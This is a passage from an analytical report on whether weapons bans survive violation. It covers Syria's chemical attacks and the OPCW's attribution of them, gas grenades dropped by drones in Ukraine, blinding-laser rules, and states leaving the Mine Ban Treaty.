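| Threatened strike and disarmament deal, August to September 2013 | Nearly four months without a listed attack, then regular use of chlorine from April 2014 |
| American strike, April 2017 | No more confirmed sarin attacks, but chlorine attacks continued |
| American, British and French strikes, April 2018 | Chlorine attacks almost stopped |

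Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that the strikes restored deterrence, but they were writing only ten months after the second round. Another explanation is that the government had fewer towns left to frighten into surrender. Douma surrendered the day after the gas attack, six days before the missiles arrived, and by the end of that summer the government had retaken the other rebel areas around Damascus and in the south.

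Later events favour the deterrence explanation but don't settle the matter. From April 2019 to March 2020 the government fought an offensive in and around Idlib, where it had used chlorine dozens of times in 2015. It again had a military need for gas but mostly did not use it. The United States accused it of one chlorine attack during the campaign, in May 2019.

The two rounds of strikes may have differed mainly in what they punished. The first was a response to sarin attacks, which then stopped. In 2018 the three governments used force over chlorine for the first time and said they would do so again. In both cases Assad seems to have complied with the rule his opponents were enforcing, which was narrower than the treaty.

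The Security Council had not authorised the strikes, and most international lawyers think they breached a different rule, the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Few governments wanted to object. When Russia asked the Council to condemn the 2018 strikes, only three of its 15 members voted in favour.

### How investigators won the power to name the attacker

At first, international investigators in Syria had no authority to assign blame. The UN team that went to Ghouta could report only whether chemical weapons had been used, and on 16 September 2013 it confirmed that rockets had delivered sarin on a relatively large scale. It also published the angles at which some of the rockets had landed, which let outsiders draw their own conclusions about who had fired them.

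The OPCW's fact-finding mission, set up in April 2014 to investigate the chlorine attacks, had the same limit. The Jerusalem Post reports, for example, that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe a chlorine cylinder had been used as a weapon in the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, but did not identify the attacker.

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN-OPCW body to fill the gap. Once the fact-finding mission had established that an attack took place, the joint body was to identify those involved "to the greatest extent feasible" (OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2016). By October 2016 it had found the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State responsible for one mustard gas attack.

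Syria rejected the findings, saying in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2016) that it had hit the places in question with conventional weapons only and had no need of chlorine. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions. That October the joint body found Syria responsible for the sarin at Khan Shaykhun. In under four weeks, Russia vetoed three proposals to extend the joint body's mandate, and the body closed on 17 November 2017.

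Britain and its allies then took the question to the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, who can take decisions by a two-thirds majority and have no veto. On 27 June 2018, less than three months after Douma, the members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work a year later.

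The team's standard of proof is again "reasonable grounds", which most international inquiries use. It requires a sufficient and reliable body of information, but is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. According to the team's fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) published in January, the team cannot convict individuals, compel anyone to hand over evidence, or formally rule that a state has broken the convention. It establishes facts, and governments and courts decide the consequences.

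That report is about the attack on Kafr Zeita. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples. They examined corrosion inside the cylinder and on its brass valve, and considered whether somebody could have staged the scene. They concluded that a helicopter from Hama airbase, under the control of an elite unit called the Tiger Forces, had dropped the cylinder near a hospital. The chlorine injured 35 identified people and affected dozens more. The public version redacts the commander's name.

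By the end of January 2026, the two bodies had blamed the Syrian government for ten attacks:

| Attack | Chemical | Date of finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, April 2014 | Chlorine | August 2016 | 2 years 4 months |
| Sarmin, March 2015 | Chlorine | August 2016 | 1 year 5 months |
| Qaminas, March 2015 | Chlorine | October 2016 | 1 year 7 months |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | October 2017 | 6 months |
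| Latamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | Sarin twice, chlorine once | April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

Ten attacks are about 3 per cent of those that Schneider and Lütkefend attribute to the government, and Ghouta is not among the ten. That share understates how well the world knew who was responsible, because governments and journalists usually blamed Assad within days. An official finding mainly helps to persuade undecided people, who may not trust American or French intelligence, and to provide a legal basis for punishment. Most of the findings came late for both purposes. Russia's vetoes account for much of the delay, since the quickest finding came from the body that Russia closed.

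### Suspension, prosecution and restoration

The OPCW team's first report, on the attacks in Latamenah, led to the only penalty that the convention's members imposed as a group. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and any chemical weapons it still had, and to settle the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights. This was the first such suspension of any member, according to the AP report in Newsday (2026).

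Syria lost its rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that it remained a member with all its duties, and could still attend meetings and submit documents. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the penalty largely symbolic but a political signal.

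The suspension failed to sway Assad, who met none of the three demands in the more than three years he remained in power. But it put on record that 87 governments still considered Syria bound by the rule four years after the attacks, when few of them had anything to gain by saying so.

The OPCW's refusal to close the file proved more useful. Its inspectors had raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration since 2014 and had resolved only seven, so they knew what to ask for when rebels overthrew Assad. By June 2026 the new government had hosted 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

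On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal with 67 sponsors. The Council welcomed Syria's progress, including a corrected declaration and the first steps towards destroying what remained (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

Syria had not completed all the measures that the 2021 decision required before it could get its rights back. Abdulghany notes that 19 of the 26 problems were still open ten days before the vote. The members had got round this requirement the previous November by letting the Council take "any progress made" into account. That decision, OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), also states that it creates no precedent.

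A future violator will cite the end of Syria's penalty as a precedent, but the members were probably right to lift it. They had imposed it to obtain cooperation, and continuing it after Syria began to cooperate would have given the new government less reason to keep cooperating. Syria must still declare and destroy its weapons. It would have been cleaner if the members had written a condition in 2021 that allowed for partial restoration of Syria's rights.

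The people who ordered the attacks can still be prosecuted after the state regains its rights. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad in November 2023 over the attacks of August 2013. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was a sitting head of state when it was issued, and judges replaced it within days. Assad lives in Russia, which is unlikely to hand him over. CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that in September Syria was preparing its first court hearing for suspects linked to the programme. The OPCW passes its evidence to a UN body that builds case files for such trials, so slow investigations may still lead to punishment, but years too late to deter attacks.

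### The weapons Assad kept

In May 2026, inspectors found the clearest proof of Assad's deception. They discovered dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria added the find to its declaration in June.

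In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. Its head called this the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). In late November Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

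Much more may remain. Assad's government declared 26 sites, and OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports more than 100 other suspected sites. By May inspectors had visited just over 20. Threats forced them to leave the country for several weeks in the spring, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone could establish what had happened to them. The work will need about 12.3 million euros in extra funding in 2027.

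The discovery also shows why the word "declared" mattered. In January 2016 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons Syria had declared. Many people took this to mean that Syria had disarmed, but the OPCW had never accepted the declaration as complete. Negotiators of similar deals should expect the violator to keep something back, and should include the power to search undeclared sites. The convention already allowed surprise inspections of such sites, but no member ever requested one in Syria.

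### When the threat of punishment deters

Whether a potential violator is deterred depends on two probabilities as well as the size of the penalty. Let *p* be the chance that others name it, *q* the chance that they punish it once they have named it, *C* the cost of the punishment and *G* the gain from the violation. The threat deters only if

*p* × *q* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose a violator gains 30 from a violation and loses 100 if punished. If the chance of being named is 0.9 but the chance of punishment once named is only 0.2, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18, which is less than the gain. If the chance of punishment rises to 0.6, the expected loss rises to 54 and exceeds the gain.

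Better investigation would not make the threat work in the first case, because the expected cost would be only 20 even if the violator were certain to be named. When *p* is 0.9, the threat works only if the chance of punishment exceeds one in three.

Delay also makes a punishment count for less. If a government discounts a punishment by 20 per cent for each year of delay, one that is five years away loses about two thirds of its weight, and the 54 shrinks to about 18. The finding on Douma took almost five years.

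Punishing innocent governments by mistake also weakens the threat. A government gains nothing by complying if others will punish it anyway, so deterrence depends on how much a violation raises the risk of punishment. Suppose rebels could stage attacks well enough that an innocent government had a 30 per cent chance of punishment. Breaking the rule would then add only 54 − 30 = 24 to the expected penalty, which is less than the gain from breaking it. Investigators therefore have good reason to take claims of staging seriously, as the OPCW's team did at Kafr Zeita, even when the claims come from the violator's allies.

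The numbers are invented, but the condition fits the Syrian record fairly well. After Ghouta, Assad was likely to be blamed for a large attack but unlikely to be punished, because Russia could veto sanctions in the Security Council. Foreign governments used force after only two of roughly 330 government attacks. Both of those attacks produced horrifying pictures, so the average understates the risk for attacks of that kind. Assad could reduce the risk by using a less deadly chemical, in smaller amounts, on towns that few foreigners had heard of, and from 2014 he did so regularly.

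Analysts disagree about how much Assad gained from using chemical weapons. *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons*, an analysis from the American think tank FPRI, calls the attacks largely ineffective militarily. Schneider and Lütkefend agree that the attacks barely moved the front lines, but argue that they helped break civilians' will to resist. In Douma, residents begged the rebels to negotiate, and one member of the negotiating committee said the gas attack had added to the pressure to give up.

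Gas was only a small part of the violence, however. Rescuers counted more than 23,000 projectiles in the Eastern Ghouta offensive, compared with the 19 chlorine attacks, so the town might well have surrendered without it. If the regime gained little from using gas, a modest but reliable penalty could have been enough to deter it. Schneider and Lütkefend think that a single salvo at the helicopter fleet in 2014 would have seriously disrupted both the chemical attacks and the conventional bombing. Nobody tried this. It might have led to a clash with Assad's allies, although the later strikes did not.

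States rarely penalise violators reliably. Jennifer Erickson's study *Punishing the Violators?* (2020) describes how inconsistently they use arms embargoes and economic sanctions to enforce norms. Syria fits the pattern. Western governments sanctioned Syrians involved in the programme, but the Security Council, which can bind every state, imposed no sanctions for chemical attacks. The Council had sanctioned North Korea after each nuclear test, but North Korea had less protection from the permanent members than Syria did.

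The remedy is to settle as much as possible before the next violation. In Resolution 2118, the Security Council promised measures but left them to a later vote. A coalition of willing states could instead agree on a list of sanctions in advance and apply them whenever an independent body names a violator, with no further vote. The coalition should also specify the smallest breach that would trigger sanctions. Governments seldom make such commitments, presumably because they would have to punish a state they may later need.

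### Whether the taboo held

About a month after Ghouta, Price argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo. Both sides in the war denied using chemical weapons, which implied that they accepted the rule. The outcry was wide, and governments reacted much more strongly than they had to Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s. Syria had also joined the convention. Price added that no "stampede of would-be violators" was waiting to follow Assad.

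Later events weakened the first part of this argument. Within eight months Syria, by then a member of the convention, was using chlorine regularly and still denying that it did. By 2017 Price himself called the lack of response a serious failure that had no doubt encouraged Assad. He still held that the taboo was intact, because every accused party denied the attacks and even President Trump had felt moved to enforce it.

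Denial is easy, and in Syria it did harm as well as good. It left the rule unchallenged, since no government argued that gas was acceptable, but it also gave Russia grounds to reject each finding, block sanctions and shut down the investigators. As late as June 2026, when inspectors were finding Assad's hidden rockets, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself". Young (2018) consulted four experts after the Douma strikes for *Has the Use of Chemical Weapons Become A New Norm*. Alex Simon, who came closest to addressing this problem, thought the strikes proved that the taboo still carried weight, but that it had lost the broad consensus it had enjoyed in the 1990s.

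Price's prediction about other states has held up better. Six states were outside the convention when he wrote in 2013 and four by 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. FPRI's case for erosion rests on Syria and two assassination plots. North Korean agents killed their leader's half-brother with the nerve agent VX in 2017, and Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy with another nerve agent, Novichok, in 2018. These were serious breaches of the norm, but secret attempts to kill individuals differ from gassing towns, and neither government admitted involvement.

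The more worrying case is Sudan. In 2025 the United States concluded that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in the country's civil war the previous year, and imposed sanctions. Sudan denied it. If the accusation is right, another government has copied Assad's limited use of chemical weapons against domestic enemies, which went largely unpunished. One such case since Ghouta is far from a rush to use these weapons, but a slow spread would also look like this at the start.

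Bentley (2016) raises a different objection in *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo*, arguing that politicians used the taboo to serve their own policies and that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse. The first claim has some merit. Schneider and Lütkefend think that Obama singled out chemical weapons partly to limit American involvement in the war. They argue that Assad used gas, like sieges and barrel bombs, to terrorise civilians, and that an opponent who objected only to gas signalled to him that the other methods would go unpunished.

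The second claim depends on what would have happened otherwise. Price replied to similar critics in 2013 that about 100,000 deaths from other weapons had not led any country to take meaningful action, so the focus on gas had not displaced a better policy. Charli Carpenter, answering him, still worried that the reaction to gas might have made conventional atrocities easier to commit. Neither had evidence on that point. Price's argument is stronger than Carpenter's for 2013, when no government was close to intervening for any other reason, but it is weaker for the following year, when the disarmament deal needed Assad's cooperation and removing him would have put it at risk.

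The prohibition survived by the definition used here. Most states obeyed it throughout, nobody defended breaking it, and its members kept treating Syria as bound, whoever was in charge in Damascus. But it did little to protect people in Kafr Zeita or Douma, mostly because of the veto. The same veto would shield Russia, which is accused of using gas in Ukraine. The OPCW's members have found a small penalty that Russia cannot block. In November 2023, they declined for the first time to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council, though the invasion of Ukraine probably lost it more votes than chemical weapons did.

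## Violations at the edge of a definition: riot-control gas in Ukraine and blinding lasers

Reports of gas attacks in Ukraine have drawn a weak response, partly because of Russia's veto and partly because of the chemical involved. Most of the munitions Ukraine reports contain tear gas, which police use legally all over the world. When an act is this close to what a rule allows, each instance does little visible harm, and outsiders may not see why the rule forbids it. The ban on blinding lasers has a similar weakness, because it leaves armies free to use lasers that only dazzle people.

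### Why police may use tear gas and armies may not

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a riot-control agent as any chemical not on its control lists that quickly irritates or disables people, with effects that wear off soon after exposure ends. Members may use these agents for law enforcement but promise not to use them "as a method of warfare". They must declare which agents they hold, but the convention doesn't limit the amount, so a depot full of tear-gas grenades isn't evidence of a violation without evidence of how they were used.

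One reason to restrict tear gas more tightly in war than in policing is that soldiers under a gas cloud cannot tell whether it is tear gas or something lethal, and they may retaliate with something worse. Both sides in the First World War used tear gas before they used chlorine. Another reason is that an army can use tear gas to force people into the open and shoot them, whereas police usually want a crowd to go home. American forces in Vietnam used CS, the most common modern tear gas, to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers.

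The convention does not define "method of warfare", and the United States claims some exceptions, such as for rescuing downed aircrew and controlling rioting prisoners of war. Dropping tear gas into an occupied trench clearly counts as a method of warfare even if those exceptions are accepted.

*Gas from Above* (2026), a Small Wars Journal study by a former OPCW employee, describes how drones in Ukraine use gas to drive soldiers out of cover. It draws on 18 videos, 50 photographs and 31 comments from Telegram. An operator hovers a drone over a trench or dugout and drops a gas grenade. Earth walls stop the fragments of a small explosive grenade, but gas gets past them. The soldiers run into the open, where a second drone or a mortar attacks them. Most of the soldiers whom gas helps to kill die in these follow-up attacks, so a count of deaths from gas leaves them out.

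### What the inspectors confirmed

On 20 September 2024, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone and then something hitting the ground. A soldier who went to look found a grenade, smelled something pungent, and had watering eyes for about five minutes. Ukrainian investigators arrived two days later and collected the grenade, soil from a dark stain beside it, and soil from about ten metres away for comparison.

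OPCW (2024) reports that a team travelled to Ukraine at the country's request and took custody of the three samples. The team checked the seals, interviewed four people in private and examined the data embedded in the photographs and videos. Two laboratories working separately then found CS in the grenade and in the stained soil. One also found a trace of CS in the comparison sample.

Two more reports followed in 2025. The first covered three incidents from October 2024, and the laboratories found CS in all three. The second, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), concerned a drone that crashed near the village of Mariivka on 28 February 2025 after a border guard decided to shoot at it. A guard had intercepted the drone's video and recognised power lines crossing the Dnieper between his post and the Russian-held nuclear plant on the far bank. The laboratories found CS in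 both grenades recovered from the crash site.

OPCW-designated laboratories have confirmed CS from five incidents on the front line. The inspectors did not say who dropped the grenades. *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* (Rozei, 2025) reports the OPCW secretariat's explanation that Ukraine's request gave it a mandate only to check that the grenades came from the front line, not to trace their origin. According to *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, from the British defence institute RUSI, the first report did not decide whether anyone had used the CS as a weapon. Ukrainian investigators collected all the samples, so the findings depend on the records of who handled the samples.

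### What remains an allegation

Ukraine claims far more incidents than the laboratories have examined. Its general staff had counted 626 by January 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog finds prohibited CS tear gas use against Ukraine forces* (2024). FDD (2024), an American think tank, put the Ukrainian total at 4,600 or more in November 2024, and United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, put it at over 6,900 in February 2025. The total reached 9,905 by the end of June, over 12,500 by March 2026 and over 14,000 by November.

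The total keeps growing, but the monthly rate has fallen since summer 2025. These figures imply about 400 new cases a month during 2024, 700 to 800 a month from that winter to summer 2025, about 300 a month until March 2026, and fewer than 200 a month since. The rates are rough because the totals are rounded and come from more than one Ukrainian body.

They are also counts of reports, not of proven attacks. Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW said in its *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 109th session* that prosecutors had received over 6,000 reports by July 2025 and verified 72 of them. The others may still be true, since investigators can seldom reach a trench under fire. Even the 72 verified reports would show a serious pattern of violation if Russian forces were responsible.

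The chloropicrin allegation is more serious. Chloropicrin is a choking agent from the First World War that appears on one of the convention's control lists, so the exception for police does not cover it. The United States accused Russia of using it in May 2024, and Dutch and German intelligence agencies reached the same conclusion in 2025. The head of Dutch military intelligence called the use of chemicals "a large-scale program", according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia accused of escalating chemical weapons attacks against Ukraine*. The reported munitions included light bulbs and bottles filled with the chemical and hung from drones. The agreement of three governments makes the allegation somewhat more credible, but all three support Ukraine, outsiders have seen little of their evidence, and none of the three OPCW reports confirms that chloropicrin was used.

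The United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned Russian military units, institutes and officials over the alleged attacks. These sanctions probably deter very little, because Russia was already under heavy sanctions for the invasion and a violator weighs only the extra penalty for using gas.

Russia denies the allegations and accuses Ukraine in return. According to FDD, Russia told the OPCW in November 2024 that the inspectors' work confirmed only Ukrainian use of riot-control agents. In September 2026 its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, questioned the experts' honesty and pointed out that they had still not named a culprit, the state broadcaster Vesti reported. That November he said that Russia regularly recorded Ukrainian use of chloropicrin and riot-control agents, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti.

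The Small Wars Journal study gives some independent support to a much weaker version of the Russian charge. It found a few cases in which Ukrainian forces had used gas grenades, contrary to Ukraine's assurance that they never do, but no sign that the practice was common or organised.

Russia has not argued that tear gas is acceptable in war. The two governments dispute the facts, but both accept the rule in their statements.

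### The request for an attribution body

On 7 July 2025, Ukraine asked the OPCW's director-general to take steps towards an independent body to investigate the attacks and name those responsible. It has not received one. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), delivered that October, he told members that the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" and that only they could take decisive action.

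Ukraine got a weaker form of help. The 2018 decision that led to the OPCW's attribution team for Syria also lets a member investigating an attack on its own territory ask for experts. RUSI had pointed out this route in 2024, noting that the director-general could agree without a vote. Ukraine became the first country to use it, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua.

The resulting 79-page report on the Illinka incident appeared on 17 November 2026. Ukrainian investigators concluded that Russian forces had dropped the grenade from a commercial drone. They had found a video of the drop on a pro-Russian Telegram channel (Meduza, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports*, 2026). The OPCW secretariat judged the investigators' procedures consistent with its own standards but did not itself attribute the attack (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine Has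 Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?*, 2026). Tarabrin said the report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026).

Two days after publication, Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander as a suspect, alleging that he ordered attacks in which his troops dropped at least seven gas grenades. On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked that the OPCW's own mechanisms be used to identify the perpetrators (Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026)).

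When a war keeps inspectors away from the site, having outside experts check the victim's investigation is a reasonable substitute. But the finding still comes from one of the two armies, so it is less likely to persuade undecided governments, the main audience for an official attribution. RUSI describes a stronger option, in which inspectors would supervise sample collection remotely. The OPCW did something similar by satellite link in Libya in 2018. Russia would object to this, as it does to the present arrangement.

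### Blinding lasers and dazzlers

The 1995 protocol bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to "cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision". Unenhanced vision means the naked eye, or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. Permanent blindness means an incurable loss of sight that leaves a person's vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes open. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what most people can see from 200 feet.

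A dazzler is a laser meant to overwhelm someone's sight briefly. Soldiers use dazzlers to stop drivers at checkpoints, and ships' crews use them to warn off boats. The ban does not cover dazzlers because they are designed to have a temporary effect. This holds even if a dazzler injures someone, since the protocol exempts blinding that is incidental to the legitimate use of lasers.

Whether a laser dazzles or injures depends a great deal on distance. Take a 1-watt green laser whose beam widens by one metre per kilometre. Ignoring the beam's initial width, its diameter *x* metres away is *x*/1000 metres. Dividing the power by the area of the beam gives its intensity in watts per square metre:

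*I* = 1 / [π(*x*/2000)²].

The usual safety limit for a quarter-second exposure to visible light is about 25 watts per square metre. This beam delivers about 5 watts per square metre at 500 metres, reaches the limit at about 225 metres, and delivers about 510 at 50 metres, roughly 20 times the limit. The limit includes a safety margin, so exceeding it does not necessarily blind anyone. But the same device could merely annoy a distant pilot and injure a driver at a checkpoint. An investigator who seized it could measure its power but would still have to prove which use its designers intended.

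Governments have reported many lasers aimed at aircraft and ship crews. These are some of the best-known cases:

| Date | Target | Alleged source | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Canadian military helicopter near Vancouver Island | Russian merchant ship | Eye injuries to two officers |
| Spring 2018 | American military aircraft in Djibouti | Chinese base | Minor eye injuries to two airmen |
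| February 2022 | Australian patrol aircraft north of Australia | Chinese warship | None |
| February 2023 | Philippine coast guard ship in the South China Sea | Chinese coast guard ship | Temporary blindness among the crew |
| July 2025 | German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea | Chinese warship | None |
| November 2025 | British air force pilots north of Scotland | Russian research ship | None |

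China denied wrongdoing in all four cases involving it. In 2023 it said its ship had used a hand-held speed detector and a green pointer. This is an application argument, because it accepts that some lasers would be unacceptable. American investigators searched the Russian merchant ship in 1997 and found no laser. None of these cases shows that anyone used a weapon designed to blind.

The closest case to a violation of the protocol on blinding lasers may be a 2003 incident in which a laser from North Korea illuminated two American helicopters without injuring their crews. Press reports suggested that the laser was a ZM-87, a Chinese device whose makers had advertised that it could damage eyes. Nobody confirmed this, and North Korea has not joined the protocol.

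There appears to be no confirmed use of a laser that the protocol bans, so the ban cannot show that prohibitions survive violation. It may have prevented blinding weapons from becoming normal. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), an essay on autonomous weapons, argues that clear and early rules such as this one steered weapons development away from the forbidden effect. That is plausible, because several countries were working on such lasers before 1995. But armies also had other ways to disable soldiers, and dazzlers met much of the remaining demand.

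### Three ways to draw a line

The same essay criticises the protocol on incendiary weapons, which covers only weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. Governments have argued for decades about munitions that burn people but have another stated purpose, such as making smoke. The laser protocol also depends on what a weapon is designed to do, yet it has caused almost no trouble. The difference probably lies less in the drafting than in how much armies wanted the weapons.

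A rule can instead forbid an effect or set a measurable limit. Each choice makes some violations easy to prove and leaves a different way round:

| Line drawn by | Example | Easy to prove | Easy to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect | The harm, from victims and samples | By causing a lesser harm, or causing the same harm indirectly |
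| Design intent | Blinding lasers | Blatant cases, as when a maker advertises the forbidden function | By giving the weapon a second, legal purpose |
| Measurable quantity | Explosive bullets under 400 grams, banned in 1868 | Which side of the line a weapon is on, if investigators can measure it | By stopping just short of the line, or preventing the measurement |

The tear-gas rule also depends on intent, but the user's rather than the designer's. The user's intent is easier to prove, because anyone who drops a gas grenade into a front-line trench is clearly not using it for riot control. In Ukraine, the difficulty is proving who dropped the grenade.

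A stronger laser rule could close some of the gaps by keeping the design test and adding a maximum intensity, measured at the shortest distance from which soldiers are supposed to use a device. Investigators could then test a captured dazzler without having to prove what its designers intended. But any device below the maximum would look officially approved. States would also have to exempt some range-finders and targeting lasers, which can be dangerous to eyes, and a violator could misuse that exemption. Even so, the parties could check a device against the limit, whereas many AI thresholds give them nothing to check.

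### How small breaches become normal

A series of small breaches can move a line further than one large breach. Suppose other states react only when an act is at least 20 per cent worse than the worst they have already tolerated. A violator that increases the harm by 15 per cent each time never provokes them. The harm doubles after five steps and quadruples after ten. If they compared every act with the original level instead, they would react at the second step, when the harm is 32 per cent above it.

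Falling coverage is an early sign that this is happening. The simplest measure is the number of news reports and official statements per incident, since raw counts can rise just because there are more attacks. The incident count can also mislead. Ukraine's monthly figure has dropped by about three-quarters since early 2025, which could mean that Russian troops are using less gas or that Ukrainian soldiers no longer bother to report it. Counting spent grenades along a fixed stretch of the front, or videos on the same Telegram channels, would help show which explanation is right.

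Condemnation can also become routine, because states can easily sign a statement that repeats last year's wording and asks for nothing new. In November 2024, 59 states signed a joint statement at the OPCW's annual conference, and two years later the 34 countries and the EU signed another. The two statements came from different groups, so the lower number does not prove that support has shrunk, and the later signatories did at least demand that the OPCW identify the perpetrators. However, the signatories Reuters named are all friendly to Ukraine, and a ban is weak if only the violator's opponents defend it.

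While Russia's diplomats denied using gas, a Russian special forces unit posted a video in January 2025 that shows an apparent gas grenade driving Ukrainian soldiers from their shelter before a drone attacks. The caption openly describes the method, so the unit presumably did not expect to be punished.

Russia's production of new gas grenades is harder to dismiss than talk. Early in the war, Russian troops adapted old Soviet gas grenades that, according to one Russian commentator, the army had apparently issued for crowd control. The grenades from Illinka and Mariivka are RG-Vos, a newer type that Russia has made only since 2023. The Small Wars Journal study concludes from the new production and steady supply to the front that gas has become accepted Russian practice. The new grenades' regular appearance in trenches makes it hard to believe that they are meant for police, although police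 could use them.

Imitation is the most serious sign, and so far there is little of it. A few Ukrainian soldiers have used gas grenades, possibly in retaliation or simply to copy Russia. In a March 2026 statement to the OPCW's council, the UK government called Russia's conduct a troubling precedent and mentioned reports of chemical weapons in Sudan, but gave no evidence linking the two. Escalation in Ukraine may be a nearer danger. According to the Small Wars Journal study, no stronger tear gas is available, so an army that wanted to clear a larger area would have reason to try a lethal chemical.

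States that want to stop this drift could respond to the total number of incidents instead of waiting for one shocking attack. They could agree, for example, to add specific sanctions after every third incident in which an OPCW laboratory confirms a chemical and an independent body identifies the user. The threshold would have to be low, because the laboratories have confirmed CS from only five incidents since 2024, and no independent body has yet identified the user in any of them.

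## Keeping the other parties in: antipersonnel landmines

No state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention over the gas attacks in Ukraine, but five states left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five left legally, and nobody had accused them of laying mines. The remaining parties therefore have no violator to punish and must find other ways to preserve the ban.

### What the treaty achieved without the largest armies

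The treaty's founders went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. Earlier talks on mines had required every state's agreement and produced only modest limits. Global Rift recounts that in October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a complete ban. Governments that didn't want a ban could stay away, and 122 countries signed.

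| Measure | Around the time of signing | Recently |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or injured each year | About 25,000 (estimate) | 6,929 in 2025 |
| Countries with mined land | 99 in 1999 | 57 in 2024 |
| Countries that make the mines or reserve the right to | More than 50 had made them | 12, of which four appear active |
| UN vote on the treaty (for, against, abstaining) | 142, 0, 18 in 1997 | 173, 1, 14 in 2024 |

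Members have also destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), and 32 members have cleared every minefield they knew of. Open trade in mines between states had almost stopped by the late 1990s. In 2019 the annual survey found only one government, Myanmar's, laying new mines.

The treaty was only part of the reason casualties fell. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty was signed, and several large wars ended in the following decade. The casualty figures are also not strictly comparable, since the first is an estimate and the second counts only recorded cases. But a fall this large is hard to explain without the ban, especially as countries outside it also mostly stopped using the mines.

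### How the treaty began to lose members

*Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the campaign group ICBL-CMC, reports that Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022. It describes the contamination as evidence of the most widespread use in decades. Russian drones have dropped small blast mines on residential areas of Kherson. At least 46 countries besides Ukraine have condemned Russia's use of mines or expressed concern, but Russia has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so the treaty gives them no procedure to use against it.

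Ukraine, which is a member, has used the mines too. In 2022, Ukrainian rockets apparently scattered mines in and around the Russian-held city of Izium, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. Ukraine opened an investigation but has not told the other members the result. By 2025, soldiers on both sides were posting evidence of Ukrainian drones dropping mines, some of them home-made.

Ukraine was well supplied with mines because of an older breach. It had missed the June 2010 deadline for destroying its Soviet stockpile and still reported nearly 3.4 million mines for 2024. The other members had complained for years but imposed no penalty.

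On 20 November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine antipersonnel mines, and it announced a second transfer on 2 December. The transfers reversed the US halt on exports that began in 1992 and the administration's own 2022 policy. By accepting the mines, Ukraine violated the Mine Ban Treaty, which the United States has never joined.

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his country would leave too.

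| Withdrawal took effect | Who left | Notice given in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
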